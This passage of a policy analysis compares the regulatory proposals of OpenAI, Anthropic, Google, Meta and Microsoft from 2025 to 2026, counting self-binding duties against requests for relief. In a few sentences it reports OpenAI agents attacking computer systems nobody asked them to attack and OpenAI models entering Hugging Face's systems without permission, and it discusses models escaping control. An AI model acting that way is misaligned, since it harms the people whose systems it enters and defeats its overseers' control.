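| Duties on developers | **Relief:** no restrictions on open models | **Self-binding:** voluntary, industry-led standards. **Others:** laws against deepfake fraud | **Self-binding:** risk-based practices developed with federal agencies |
| Export controls and Chinese models | **Relief:** no controls on open model weights | **Self-binding:** support for export controls | **Self-binding:** support for export controls, including limits on the spread of model weights |
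| Government testing capacity | – | **Government:** proper resources for NIST | **Government:** research on evaluating dangerous capabilities |
| Energy permits | **Relief:** a nationwide permit for data centres | **Relief:** easier permits for data centres | **Relief:** simpler rules for nuclear power and transmission |
| Copyright | **Relief:** an executive order declaring AI training fair use | **Government:** release publicly funded data for training | – |
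| Liability | – | – | – |

Carvão and colleagues say Microsoft and Amazon support export controls but quote no specific proposal from either. Such controls would apply to both companies' own exports, so their support appears in the table as self-binding.

Five of the six companies, all except Anthropic, also complained about differing state laws.

### Export controls and Chinese models

The sharpest disagreement was over export controls. Anthropic wanted the government to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China within the existing limits. It also wanted to lower the threshold below which orders were exempt from review. At the time, buyers in many countries could order up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic also proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling be required to sign an agreement with the United States before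 hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

All of these rules would apply to chip makers and foreign buyers. Anthropic's proposal to restrict exports of "certain model weights" would also apply to Anthropic, but it would have little effect on a developer that keeps its weights private, while Meta would have had to change its business.

OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers of countries in the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, but move many more countries into the top tier and remove national caps on computing power. It recommended viewing the world as a "Total Addressable Market", a sales term for everyone who might buy a product. China and its allies would stay in the bottom tier, without access to American AI. OpenAI suggested that security rules for data centres in friendly countries could ban Huawei chips and Chinese models that create privacy and security risks,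 and could also cover cybersecurity and the protection of model weights. The cybersecurity and model-weight rules might have constrained OpenAI's own operations abroad, but it named no standard, so the added burden is unclear.

Google complained of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", and Meta opposed controls on open weights. Each wanted lighter rules for what it hoped to export. Anthropic, which sold neither chips nor weights, was the only one of these four companies that did not ask for looser rules.

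### Copyright and liability

The companies proposed no copyright rules that would bind themselves. Training a model involves copying large amounts of text, images and other work, and American courts were still deciding when fair use allows this without the owner's permission. OpenAI argued that if Chinese developers could use any data while American companies lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". It objected to European rules that let owners opt out of having their work used, and wanted the US government to weigh in on lawsuits where it saw fundamental principles at risk. Google wanted exceptions that would spare developers lengthy negotiations with data holders, and Meta asked for an executive order.

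None of the three proposed paying owners, honouring opt-outs or publishing a list of training sources, even as a voluntary practice. OpenAI mentioned protecting "the rights and interests of content creators", but proposed no rule for doing so.

Anthropic made no proposal on copyright, although it had a stake in the issue because authors had sued it over its training data in August 2024. Leaving copyright out kept its self-binding rate higher, so the gap between Anthropic and the other companies partly reflects which topics each company chose to write about.

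On liability, Google proposed that whoever has most control over a step in building or using an AI system should be responsible for that step. Taken at face value, this makes the developer liable for its own training and testing. But Google went on to discuss only harms for which it thought developers should not be responsible, writing, "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users." A developer may not know what a customer is doing with its model, but Google's sentence makes no exception for the difficult cases, in which the developer could have foreseen the misuse and made it harder.

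OpenAI repeated its January offer of voluntary testing in return for preemption, but widened the reward to include "liability protections". Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, explained the incentive in an interview for Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025): "you don't have to go through the state stuff". In its January blueprint, OpenAI had wanted users to take responsibility for what they do with AI, but two months later it asked for legal protection for developers. A company could leave the testing programme at any time, and OpenAI did not say whether it would then lose the protection.

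### The Harvard study

Carvão and colleagues at Harvard read 45 submissions closely, 16 of them from large technology companies, and used a language model to sort all 10,068. They first compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models' labels matched about 99% of the time for the type of institution and about 85% of the time for the institution's view of AI. They then used Gemini for the full set because it cost much less.

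Gemini discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the remaining 9,583, large technology companies sent 16, smaller ones and venture capital firms sent 249, and everyone else sent 9,318. Each comment received up to two of six labels, including "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk".

The researchers found that the companies agreed on American leadership, more infrastructure and light regulation, but disagreed on much else. They classed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists, and Microsoft as a "responsible AI advocate" for supporting voluntary standards and documentation. Advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from industry, with Anthropic the notable exception. Civil rights groups wanted legally enforceable bias audits and ways for people to seek redress. Another 463 responses from outside the technology industry received only one label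 because they contained no detailed policy. Many of these respondents called AI training a theft of creative work.

The finding about Anthropic fits the coding above, but the labels describe a commenter's values, not who would have to act. The labeling instructions also make it harder to tell whether a company proposed to bind itself. Under them, the model had to label any comment about American leadership in a global race as coming from a national security hawk. It could use "responsible AI advocate" for such a comment only if the focus was clearly on fairness or ethics, and mentioning accountability was not enough. A company that proposed audits of itself as a way to beat China might therefore not be labeled a "responsible AI advocate", even though that label best fits the proposal.

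The study also misquotes Anthropic as warning that the theft of a single model could "collapse the export control regime". In its submission, Anthropic wrote that such a theft could "significantly harm" the regime.

### What the final Plan took up

The administration published its Action Plan in July 2025. Dinesh, a student at Georgetown University, compared its 30 policy goals with submissions from the six companies above and the defence contractor Palantir. The closest matches were on permits. OpenAI had asked for exemptions from the National Environmental Policy Act, under which federal agencies review a project's environmental effects. Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centres. The Plan contains a version of each.

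Dinesh also traced passages on state regulation, model evaluation and open models to the companies. Each passage either lightens rules for developers or promises government work and support, and none imposes a new duty on a frontier developer.

Industry did worse on export controls. Google, OpenAI and Meta had all argued for looser rules, but the administration chose stricter enforcement. Dinesh concludes that industry has less influence when its requests conflict with national security. Anthropic, however, had asked for more enforcement money, and it wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own. The other three companies also got some of what they wanted, because the Commerce Department had already announced in May that it would rescind the diffusion rule.

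Dinesh's evidence of influence is weaker than the matches suggest. The study rules out coincidence because American law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive. That duty applies when an agency makes regulations, and the Action Plan is not a regulation. An official who already wanted faster permits could have written the same passage without reading any submissions, although Meta's very specific requests are harder to explain that way. Dinesh also credits the plan's support for open models mainly to Meta, saying that no other leading AI company discussed the subject. But OpenAI wrote that the country needs both open and closed models.

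### OpenAI's answer in October 2025

That autumn OSTP asked which federal regulations were holding AI back. OpenAI (2025) replied on 27 October, mostly about electricity. It wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, faster permits, and more tax credits.

OpenAI again proposed exchanging voluntary testing for legal protection, now with CAISI as the testing body. It added that federal regulation "should not outpace consensus-based standards" and that any new rules should have expiry dates and protect companies that follow recognised standards. It also wanted to exempt sensitive technical data that companies share with CAISI from freedom of information requests. OpenAI dropped the requirement to give computing power to universities, so it no longer proposed any new mandatory duty on itself. It made some promises, such as helping 10 million Americans improve their AI skills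 by 2030, but these concerned jobs and energy rather than the risks of its models.

Two of the relief requests could make models safer. OpenAI wanted immunity from prosecution for companies that test, under strict controls, whether their models can produce child abuse material, because the test itself may break the law. It also wanted export rules to stop delaying vetted staff from testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Both requests count as relief because they would lift a constraint on OpenAI, but a government that cared only about safety might still grant them.

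### How far the question shaped the answers

One objection is that a company asked about burdensome rules will naturally list the rules it finds burdensome, and the record supports this. OpenAI proposed licences when NTIA asked about accountability, and liability protection when the White House asked about AI dominance. It treated copyright as urgent in March 2025 but did not mention it in its October answer to a question about federal regulations. A fall in the self-binding rate between two consultations may therefore reflect a change in the question, the political climate or the company's own views, and the submissions are not enough to tell which.

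Comparisons within a single call are more reliable, because every company saw the same wording. NITRD describes a request for "priority actions", which could include duties as well as relief. Civil rights groups asked for audits, Anthropic proposed required testing, and OpenAI proposed requiring AI companies to support universities. The wording cannot explain why Google asked for relief on five of the six subjects and Anthropic on only one.

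Answering an official question may have softened what Anthropic wrote. In 2023 the company wanted mandatory disclosure of evaluations, but in March 2025 it asked the administration only to "encourage" companies to share more information. Four months later, commenting on the finished AI Action Plan rather than answering an official question, Anthropic called transparency standards for AI development a crucial next step.

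## The regulatory plans the companies published in 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law that would place mandatory duties on frontier developers, including themselves. Each company chose what its plan would cover, so it can't blame a consultation's wording for what it left out. Both plans went well beyond what the companies had told the White House in March 2025. They differ mainly on whether anyone outside a company should be able to stop it from releasing a model. Anthropic's position on this became weaker when its staff turned the plan into a draft bill.

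### OpenAI's June blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contains seven minimum duties for frontier developers:

1. Evaluate models for severe risks, apply safeguards, and explain why the remaining risks are under control.
2. Publish a safety framework and regular transparency reports.
3. Hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance (large developers only).
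4. Report critical safety incidents involving deployed models.
5. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders.
6. Protect employees who report safety concerns.
7. Face enforceable consequences for breaking these rules.

The severe risks include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

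OpenAI built the list from the California, New York and Illinois laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules and Congress then adopts them. Most of the duties would therefore change little at OpenAI, which already had similar ones under California law. When Anthropic endorsed the California bill, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that many frontier companies, including OpenAI, already followed. The yearly audit is the main addition, and Illinois will require one anyway from 2028.

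The seventh duty is vague, because OpenAI names no fine. But OpenAI also wrote that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". This is a change from March 2025, when it asked for "liability protections" for companies that joined voluntary testing, although the word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protections.

OpenAI changed its position on testing even more. In 2025 it wanted testing to be "purely voluntary". It now proposes that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and would then recommend improvements. OpenAI wrote that CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments", so the developer would still decide whether to release the model. It would, however, have to publish the findings and say how it had responded.

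That counts here as a duty, not a stop power. A developer could publish a report in which CAISI called its model dangerous and release the model the same day. The bad publicity would deter some companies, and a court hearing a later damages claim could read the report. But a company more worried about losing a race than about criticism could still release its model.

Congress would also set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or any other capacity, the developer could deploy "without penalty". There is a good argument for a deadline, since without one an understaffed office could delay every release for months, which would amount to a power to block releases that Congress had never granted. But a government could make the duty ineffective by underfunding CAISI, which was already a tiny office in November 2026.

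The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, found that OpenAI's plan depends on tests and institutions that do not exist yet. Under the plan, mandatory evaluations would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, but OpenAI doesn't say when that would be or who would decide. CAISI would first need a permanent legal basis, secure computers for classified work and faster hiring. OpenAI also wants regular technical assessments by outside organisations that CAISI has certified, but CAISI would have to create the certification process. One of the first subjects would be recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI concedes policymakers have no reliable way to measure.

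These assessments would still be a substantial new burden if they happened. They would cover a company's security, its internal monitoring, and the powerful models it uses internally but has not released. A pre-release test would not cover a model that the company never intended to sell.

Some of the blueprint's other proposals would burden competitors more than OpenAI. One would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with CAISI, so the ban would mostly exclude developers without one. OpenAI also wanted tighter export controls on chips, reversing its March 2025 request to loosen the limits for most countries.

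### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in the same month. The rules would apply to companies that develop models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, which removes much of the doubt about whether the rules cover Anthropic and Google. The spending test would cover a company that trains very large models before it has many customers.

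Large developers would already be familiar with some of the duties: publishing and following a safety framework, publishing a "system card" on the risks of each major new model, and protecting whistleblowers. According to Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the plan goes further than California and New York law by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

Anthropic proposes requiring a company to publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would cover every model the company offers to customers, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It would explain how each model could contribute to a catastrophe, what the company had done about it and how much risk remained. The public version should be candid enough that a reader would reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything.

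The independent evaluator would check those conclusions. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would then say in a published review whether it disagreed with the company's assessment. The company could protect trade secrets but could not otherwise restrict what the evaluator published, including complaints about the company's conduct during the review. The review would be a harder test than the Illinois audit, which mainly checks whether a company has followed its own framework.

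Anthropic recognised that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, a problem it calls "evaluator shopping". It suggested that government could rate evaluators on their rigour and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. It also suggested licensing evaluators and pooling their funding so that they would not depend on the companies they review. Anthropic presented these ideas as options to explore.

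The framework is weaker than New York's law in one respect. It would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as California does, while New York gives them 72 hours.

Under Anthropic's plan, penalties would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global annual revenue, whereas the state laws set fixed maximum fines. The plan gives no percentage of revenue, so it is unclear whether the fines would come close to the EU's.

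### The optional power to block

In its summary, Anthropic wrote that government should have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, under a heading about enforcement "with teeth". The framework itself presents that authority as a set of possible approaches. It lists the fines, the whistleblower rules and the ban on false statements separately, as measures that would apply under any of those approaches.

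Under the main approach, an agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The company had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

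The agency could then seek fines or stop the company from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic then lists ways to limit the agency. Lawmakers could make it go to court for every remedy, or let it act first in an emergency, with the order reversed if a court did not uphold it. They could also forbid the agency from relying on its own assessment of a model's risk. The government then could not stop a model because its own scientists thought it dangerous if the company and its evaluator both disagreed.

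Lawmakers could also "begin with a lighter-touch model" and return to the question later, so a bill that granted no power to block a release would fit the framework, at least at first. Anthropic had reasons to be flexible, since it was writing for governments with different legal systems, and a badly designed power could let officials punish a company for its politics. But a legislator can't tell from the document which version Anthropic would fight for.

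### Counting the two June plans

This report's count covers the parts of the two plans that deal with developers: the first two of the blueprint's three sections, and Part 1 of Anthropic's framework. It uses the coding method set out earlier and treats each bullet point, each boxed recommendation and each separate duty in OpenAI's paragraphs on CAISI as one proposal. When a company limits its own proposal, as OpenAI does with the deadline, the limit counts as a condition, not a relief request. Anthropic's options for blocking a model count as a single proposal.

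OpenAI made 10 self-binding proposals and one relief request, for preemption, so its self-binding rate is 91%. The ten are the seven minimum duties, the CAISI evaluation, the technical assessments, and sharing measurements of recursive self-improvement with CAISI. Anthropic made 13 self-binding proposals and two that would bind only evaluators and other outsiders with special access to its models, for a rate of 87%. Anthropic's passage on preemption is in the government category because Anthropic mainly uses it to tell Congress what not to override. Counting it as a relief request would lower the rate to 81%.

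The strict rate counts only mandatory proposals that add a burden. For OpenAI it is 3 out of 11 (27%): the yearly audit, the CAISI evaluation and the technical assessments. For Anthropic it is 6 out of 15 (40%): the yearly certificate of compliance, the independent evaluation, security documents for the agency on request, reports on tests of its defences, penalties tied to revenue, and the power to block. The six-monthly risk reports don't count because Anthropic already published such reports. The power to block is optional, and without it Anthropic's strict rate would be 33%.

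The remaining parts of the two documents are about making society more resilient. Including them lowers OpenAI's self-binding rate to 11 out of 14 (79%) and Anthropic's to 13 out of 22 (59%). Anthropic's rate falls further because the company proposes rules for laboratories, gene-synthesis companies, software vendors and operators of critical infrastructure. These rules are hardly an attempt to burden Anthropic's competitors.

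The change over time is clearer than the difference between the companies. OpenAI's January 2025 blueprint had a self-binding rate of 71% and a strict rate of 5%. The whole June 2026 blueprint has rates of 79% and 21%. OpenAI was already writing about what AI companies should do, but it now more often calls for a law that would make it do something new.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Three months after the framework, Anthropic's chief executive went further than his company's plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

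Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its systems and staff, much as an employee would have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

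Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other companies. The commitment is coded as a voluntary proposal that binds only its author. A law would add little to Anthropic's burden while it kept its promise, but would prevent it from backing out. The second step would burden Anthropic much more, and Amodei made it depend on others. He wrote that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

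Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous but objected to Amodei's role in fixing the problem. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public, and Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. He also reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had responded favourably. Their responses don't count as proposals because they bind neither of them.

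### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reported that the draft was 37 pages long, was last edited on 29 September, and had an empty findings section and blanks for the penalties. The document never names Anthropic, and Rijo could not confirm who wrote it, but Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, publicly defended it as a translation of the June framework into legislative language.

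The draft uses the framework's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a revenue test of $500 million. Developers would publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days. The Commerce Department would be the regulator. A single federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

The conditions for a suspension are narrow. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, reach the level of harm in California's definition of catastrophic risk, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition the court and prove the case itself. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

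Apart from the preemption of state laws, safety advocates had two main complaints. One was that evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that the draft had no standards or licences for them, unlike the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had warned about this kind of evaluator shopping in June. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators later, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules.

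The other complaint was about the court. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. He also argued that a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law, because the draft would stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

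Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, on models that escape containment and on the automation of AI research. He explained the rest of it by saying that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted Anthropic, which now wanted to protect itself.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Cimino's reply, which conceded some points. He said Anthropic would rewrite the preemption language so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model could not be so high that nobody ever used the power, but argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because officials might abuse the power. He said the damage thresholds came straight from California law and that it was probably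 time to revisit them. The draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language.

Cimino had compared the court procedure to emergency orders over workplace safety and chemicals, where officials can weigh harms against benefits. Mowshowitz objected that a frontier model might do irreversible damage, so the government should be able to take it down before arguing the case. He accepted that officials might abuse this power, and wanted companies to be able to challenge its use quickly in court.

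Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, his staff had gone beyond what he intended, and the preemption terms were too broad. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

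Under the coding used here, the draft still contains many self-binding proposals. It would make outside evaluation compulsory and let a court stop a release, a power that OpenAI's blueprint explicitly rules out. But it also contains a relief request that the June framework did not, because it would bar everyone except that court from suspending a model. Whether Anthropic would end up more constrained depends on how much power officials have today. Cimino said the draft would leave other national security powers in place, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on suspension by any other official.

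The draft is unusual evidence because Anthropic did not write it for the public. Wherever the June framework gave options for blocking models or qualifying evaluators, the draft contained one that was lenient toward developers. That fits the worry that companies ask for more relief in private than in public. But it is one unfinished document, and companies often open negotiations with something they think Congress will pass.

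### The November principles

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

The speed limit is the most concrete of the new ideas. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days "as an experiment", but only before using the model for research that aims to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026) also reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to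 January.

The law would make Anthropic wait at least 46 days longer for each frontier model than it has promised to wait on its own, and few proposals in these plans add a burden that is so easy to measure. Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to promise a shorter wait, since a company that waits alone falls behind, whereas a law would also hold back its American competitors. The shorter promise therefore doesn't show that Amodei is insincere in proposing the longer wait, but it does suggest how much Anthropic is prepared to give up while its competitors give up nothing.

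Even the legal version might do little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the rule into a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are small because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might add "an extra year or two". The figures depend on the assumptions in a single forecast, but the reasoning about the previous AI model holds whatever the exact numbers.

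Other critics wanted more than a longer wait. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wanted an immediate pause in AI research and then an attempt at an international deal. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

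### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google has proposed FARO, a new oversight body funded by the industry. A levy would cost Google little for a company of its size. The proposal would bind Google firmly only if the body could compel tests, punish its funders or hold back a release. The body may also go easy on the companies that pay it, a problem Anthropic tried to address with pooled payments. Altman has suggested an international forum, which would bind nobody unless its members agreed to give it powers.

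Meta rejects review of models before release. This counts as a relief request because such a rule would apply to Meta, and it matches the company's earlier opposition to any restriction on open models. Pre-release review would matter more for an open developer than for a closed one, because testing done after the weights are public may find a danger that nobody can remove.

Microsoft's 2023 blueprint would control releases more firmly than OpenAI's plan. Microsoft proposed requiring developers of highly capable models to get a licence from a government regulator. To qualify, they would have to notify the regulator of large training runs, assess the risks and let internal and external experts test the model before release. Data centres running such models would also need licences, and their operators would have to know who their customers were.

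When Microsoft published its blueprint in 2023, its most advanced AI products used OpenAI's models. A licence for developers would have applied first to OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily, while the rules for data centres would have bound Microsoft directly. By March 2025 the company was instead recommending voluntary, industry-led standards to the White House. The 2026 comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues still used the blueprint as Microsoft's main plan, so it may be a poor guide to what the company would support now.

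### The plans side by side

The table compares the four documents that describe a system of oversight in the most detail.

| | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | Microsoft, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The most capable models and large frontier developers; no figures | Developers above 10²⁵ operations with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Developers above 10²⁵ operations, with a $500 million revenue test | Developers of highly capable models, and the data centres that run them |
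| Who tests | The developer, CAISI, yearly auditors and CAISI-certified assessors | The developer and an independent evaluator | Evaluators who certify themselves, every 180 days | Internal and external experts |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody | An agency or a court, if lawmakers choose that option | One federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The licensing authority |
| Penalty | "Enforceable consequences"; no amount | Fines that rise with global revenue; no percentage | Left blank | Refusal or loss of a licence |
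| What would be new for the author | Tests it could not refuse, published findings, a yearly audit and regular technical assessments | A published outside review, yearly certification, larger fines and possibly a block | Compulsory outside evaluation and possible suspension by a court | Licences for its data centres and for any such model it developed |

None of the three 2026 documents gives the size of a fine. A developer that expected to earn billions from an early release might accept a fine of a few million dollars, but a fine of several per cent of worldwide revenue could make it wait. OpenAI's plan depends most on what its "enforceable consequences" turn out to be, because it proposes no power to stop a company from releasing a model without the CAISI evaluation.

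## Positions on American bills and on overriding state law

A company's response to a bill is a stronger test of its willingness to be bound than its own proposals are, because someone else wrote the terms. OpenAI has changed its position the most, from opposing California's first frontier AI bill in 2024 to asking the state for stricter rules in 2026. Anthropic has more often supported bills while legislators were still debating them, though it has also asked for softer terms. Google and Meta opposed the 2024 bill, and both have wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

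### The record, bill by bill

The table lists positions that the companies took in their own names. A dash means that the letters, posts and news reports cited below contain no such position.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Opposed, August 2024; wanted federal rules | Asked for softer enforcement, July 2024; cautious support, August 2024 | Opposed, 2024; wanted alignment with federal efforts | Opposed, 2024; wanted more flexible rules |
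| California SB 53 (law since 2025) | Lobbied against it, 2025; wanted companies that signed the EU code to count as compliant. Asked California to strengthen it, August 2026 | Endorsed, September 2025 | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act (law) | Said in September 2026 that it had supported the law | Concerns about definitions and smaller companies, 2025 | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Endorsed, May 2026 | – | – | – |
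| Massachusetts evaluator provision (pending) | Supports yearly audits; objected to risk evaluations every 120 days, August 2026 | Supports, summer 2026 | At odds with Anthropic, 2026 | – |
| California SB 813, AB 1405, SB 1119 and AB 1864 | Endorsed all four, September 2026 | – | – | – |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft, June 2026) | Called it a productive step, July 2026 | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act (federal, July 2026 version) | Supported parts, including audits, September 2026 | Circulated its own draft bill, autumn 2026 | – | – |

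OpenAI also reportedly backed a second Illinois bill, SB 3444, described as a limit on developers' liability. The table leaves it out because the evidence is weaker than for the other bills. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI has supported both audits and limits on developers' liability in Illinois.

### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. An early version would also have let California's attorney general sue a company for careless safety practices before any harm occurred.

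The Future of Life Institute summarises the companies' objections. Google warned that evaluations before release and state oversight could fragment regulation. Meta called the requirements too broad. OpenAI objected to third-party evaluations and incident reporting, among other things, and warned that the bill could drive advanced research abroad. OpenAI's June 2026 plan now asks Congress for two of the duties it had opposed, a yearly outside audit and incident reporting.

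Anthropic offered to support California's SB 1047 if legislators changed it. In July 2024 it asked them to let companies choose their own precautions, and to punish a company after a catastrophe if its precautions had been poor. Legislators accepted several of its suggestions in August. The amended bill no longer let the attorney general sue over poor practices alone or created a new state agency for frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

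Under the coding used here, Anthropic made a relief request and then a self-binding proposal. The relief was significant because a regulator that can act only after a disaster can't prevent the first one. But the amended bill would still have placed firmer duties on Anthropic than any state law has since, and of the four companies, only Anthropic gave the governor a reason to sign it.

Amodei defended this approach in a December 2026 post, which the 凤凰网 news article *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reprints in Chinese translation. He described a pragmatic strategy of seeking the strictest rules that were politically achievable, and said that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had criticised it. The veto is not conclusive evidence for or against this strategy, because the concessions did not win the governor's signature, but the original bill might not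 have reached the governor at all.

Elon Musk, who ran xAI, also backed the bill, writing on X that California "should probably pass" it. His post does not count as a company position here because it came from a chief executive, although it probably carried more weight than most companies' letters.

### OpenAI's change of position

After SB 1047, the next California bill OpenAI faced was SB 53, which was lighter. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills after SB 1047 focused more on transparency than on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. A company that opposed the 2024 bill and accepted a later one may therefore have changed its mind less than it seems.

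OpenAI did not accept SB 53 at first. Its August 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* argued that consistent federal guidelines were the best way to encourage innovation and keep America's lead over China. PYMNTS quoted the letter's request that California avoid duplicating the rules of "similar democratic regimes". OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, and it wanted California to treat signatories as compliant with its own requirements. Under that arrangement, SB 53 would have applied to OpenAI without requiring it to do anything new.

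The first clear change came in Illinois. On 20 May 2026, before SB 315 became law, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported that OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois approach, including its mandatory outside audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a frequent critic of the company, told Politico this was a pleasant surprise. But the article found that the state laws OpenAI favoured were generally more permissive than safety advocates wanted.

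In an August LinkedIn post, OpenAI asked California to go beyond existing laws by amending SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Developers would have to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. OpenAI also wanted developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose protected systems their models had entered without permission.

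A month earlier, OpenAI's own models had done this to Hugging Face, so it was unusually clear that the proposed rules would have applied to OpenAI's own conduct. The rules would have added only partly to its burden, because OpenAI had already expanded its monitoring, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law would have stopped OpenAI from cutting that spending and forced less careful competitors to match it. The duty to notify victims would have been a new legal obligation for every developer.

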